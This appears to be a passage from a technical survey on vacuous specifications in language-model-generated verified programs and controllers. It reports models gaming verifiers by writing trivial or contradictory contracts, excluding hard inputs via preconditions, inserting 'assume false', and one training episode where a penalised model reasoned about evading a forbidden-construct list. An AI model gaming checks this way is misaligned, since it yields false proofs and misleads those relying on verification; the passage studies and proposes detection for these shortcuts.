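Language models can write programs together with proofs that a computer checks. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, each function has a contract with a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that describes the result. The verifier accepts a function if it can prove that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does.

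A contract with a precondition A and a postcondition G has the form "if A then G". *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that any program satisfies a contract whose precondition is always false or whose postcondition is always true. The paper connects this with vacuity checking, not with synthesis. The main difference from an arbiter or forklift is that a language model that writes the contract can choose an assumption that nothing satisfies, so it doesn't have to make anyone violate one.

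Wang and colleagues gave five language models 762 tasks, each with a finished program, and had them write the contracts and proofs using four workflows. They then examined the 7,081 results that Verus accepted and that contained the required function.

| Result of the check | Share of accepted programs |
|---|---|
| Verus proves that the precondition is always false | about 0.1% |
| Verus proves that the postcondition is always true | about 1.4% |
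| the contract fails a test with concrete inputs and outputs | 23.6% |
| Verus proves the contract equivalent to a reference contract | 46.8% |
| the contract passes the checks for triviality, test cases and comparison with the reference | 42.3% |

Contradictory preconditions are therefore very rare in this sample, and most faulty contracts are wrong in less extreme ways. Not every contract outside the last row is faulty, because a failed proof of equivalence doesn't prove a difference. The rate of trivial contracts also depends on the workflow. With GPT-4o, Verus proved the postcondition always true for about 13% of contracts from the AutoVerus workflow, but only 0.4% of those from StarVerus. AutoVerus also had the higher acceptance rate, so comparing acceptance rates alone would have ranked it above StarVerus.

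A contract can also have no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function defined in the specification. Vempaty and colleagues fault the practice of reporting only how many programs the verifier accepts. They don't blame the model, because the example in the method's prompt has no postcondition either.

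Their check takes less than ten milliseconds and requires at least one postcondition to refer to the separate specification. It rejects some meaningful postconditions written directly in the program, and it accepts a reference to a predicate that is always true. In a system that enforces this check on every component, 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

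### Excluding the difficult inputs

A precondition that can be satisfied may still exclude the inputs that make a task hard. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports five cases in which a system verified a program labelled as faulty, and in three of them the inferred precondition was stronger than the original one. One program, meant to separate groups of nested parentheses, failed on the empty string and on strings with a leading, trailing or doubled space. The inferred precondition excluded exactly these inputs, so the proof was valid but covered only inputs on which the program worked. In the other two cases, the translation turned a list of numbers into a list of integers, which excluded the decimal inputs that exposed the fault.

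This resembles a controller that meets its guarantees only by excluding the situations in which they are hard to meet. The remedy here is simple if someone knows which inputs are valid. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a precondition by the share of valid inputs it admits. Wang and colleagues likewise count a test as passed only if the precondition admits the input, so a contract can't reject a wrong output by excluding a valid input. They deliberately made the preconditions of 394 contracts too strong, and the correct input-output pairs exposed 391 of them. Their tests caught none of 72 contracts with postconditions that were too strong, because the programs still satisfied those postconditions.

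Training can also discourage strong preconditions. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for Dafny, uses a reward that depends on whether the generated specification is at least as strong as a reference. Here, a stronger specification has a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition.

### Assuming what has to be proved

Verification languages let programmers mark a statement as true without proof, for example while the rest of a program is unfinished. Everything follows from the assumption "false", so a model can write "assume false" before the difficult step and get any program accepted. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a less obvious version. A function had to determine whether all numbers in a list were below a threshold, and the model inserted an assumption that they were where it should have proved it. The check for this compares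 the assumptions in the model's program with those in the original to find additions. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) searches for known bypasses before it counts a proof as successful.

These shortcuts matter more when the verifier's result is also the training reward. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used such a reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the contract or used a forbidden construct. The thesis defines the *hack rate* as the share of verified programs that break these rules. One example is adding the precondition that an array has length zero, so that a sorting program has nothing to sort.

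*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reproduces a training episode in which a model submitted a program containing "assume false". The verifier reported success, but a separate audit rejected the program and gave it a score of −3. In the next turn, the model produced 559 lines of reasoning, which mentioned that "assume false" was on the list of forbidden constructs and raised the possibility that a plain "assume" might still be allowed. The model reached the length limit before submitting another program.

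Soares and colleagues had warned that a penalty for deception gives an agent a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They argue that designers should build a system that doesn't search for such methods. The episode fits the warning, but it is only one case, and the audit did stop the false proof. A check that rejects every added assumption leaves less room for such a search than a list of forbidden phrases does.

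### Testing whether a proof needs its goal

Proofs in mathematics can also depend on contradictory hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its vacuity check replaces the statement to be proved with an arbitrary one about which nothing is known. If the same proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict one another.

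A faulty translation of an entry on the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted this check. A translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, but two of the hypotheses, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and the other about their order, contradicted each other. As with the arbiter's two assumptions, the problem arose only when the two were combined.

The test for well-separation uses the same idea, with an impossible guarantee in place of the arbitrary statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* doesn't mention that test, so the connection is an inference. The Lean check is narrower because it covers one proof, while the test for well-separation covers every strategy the system could use.

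### Language models that write controllers

Language models now also compete with synthesis tools. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) gave reasoning models the 1,586 specifications from the LTL track of the 2025 synthesis competition. For a realizable specification, the model had to write a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. For an unrealizable one, it had to write an environment that defeats every controller. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, tested each answer. If the checker found a run that violated the specification, the reasoning model received that run and tried again.

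| Method | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| SemML, runner-up in the competition | 1,295 |
| ltlsynt, winner of the competition | 1,297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first answer | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after up to two corrections | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5, first answer | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two corrections | 1,467 |

The model checker tests one guarantee at a time. For assumptions a₁ to aₙ, it tests "if a₁ and … and aₙ, then g₁", then the same implication with g₂, and so on. This makes the computation manageable and lets the checker report to the model which guarantee its circuit violates. But every implication depends on the same assumptions, so a circuit that forces any one of them to fail passes every test. The checker then has no violating run to report, and the model receives no feedback that would prompt it to revise the circuit.

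*Natural Synthesis* does not discuss vacuous solutions or controllers that force their assumptions to fail, so its results don't show whether any of the accepted circuits behave like the arbiter that never grants a request. The question applies to only 640 of GPT-5.5's 1,392 correct first answers. The other 752 were for unrealizable specifications, where the environment has to keep the assumptions to win.

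A language model might produce such circuits less often than a synthesis tool, because signal names such as *finished* can suggest a familiar design even though the experimenters removed comments, descriptions and titles from the specifications. But a model that looks for the simplest circuit the checker will accept could find the same shortcut as a synthesis algorithm. Settling this would require inspecting the circuits.

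An engineer could do part of that inspection by using the model checker to test whether the assumptions fail in every run of the circuit. They fail in every run of the arbiter that never grants a request, so that circuit meets its specification only vacuously. This test would miss the forklift, which stops for ever only in some runs. To detect that behaviour, the engineer has to check whether the circuit's strategy is non-conflicting.

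*Natural Synthesis* also tested Gemini on 57 specifications in ordinary English. The model wrote correct circuits for about 32 of them directly, and for 30 when it first translated the English into a formal specification. The circuits were checked against formal specifications written by hand. If one of these is not well-separated, a circuit can still pass by making the environment's assumptions fail, even if it ignores the English description.

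### Which remedies carry over

The remedies for synthesis rely on a complete model of the game and a written list of assumptions. A program with a contract has both, so checks for contradictory preconditions transfer easily. If someone other than the model writes the contract, the checker can also forbid changes to it, so the model can't alter the assumptions. When the model writes the contract itself, an evaluator needs an independent description of the task, such as a reference contract, which can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

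To adapt the well-separation test to a learning agent, one could train a second agent that is rewarded only for making A false. If this agent succeeds, the original objective has a loophole, but a loophole may still exist if it fails, because training can miss behaviour that is possible. In one of Bacchiani's gridworlds, none of 28 agents with the sparse reward learned to satisfy the formula, even after two million episodes, while all 28 with the shaped reward did so within 3,000. A synthesis algorithm doesn't miss possible behaviour in this way, because it considers every state of the game.

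Non-conflicting strategies are harder to transfer, because the definition refers to everything the environment could still do after each history. Bacchiani could calculate a similar quantity exactly, the lowest vacuity that any successful policy can achieve, because the gridworlds are small and their rules are known. Bacchiani expects that engineers would have to estimate it from samples in a larger environment.

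A more basic difficulty is that neither testing the assumptions nor restricting strategies can protect a condition that nobody has written down. Bird and Layzell's oscillator experiment presumably relied on the circuit having no outside signal to pick up, but the objective did not include this condition.
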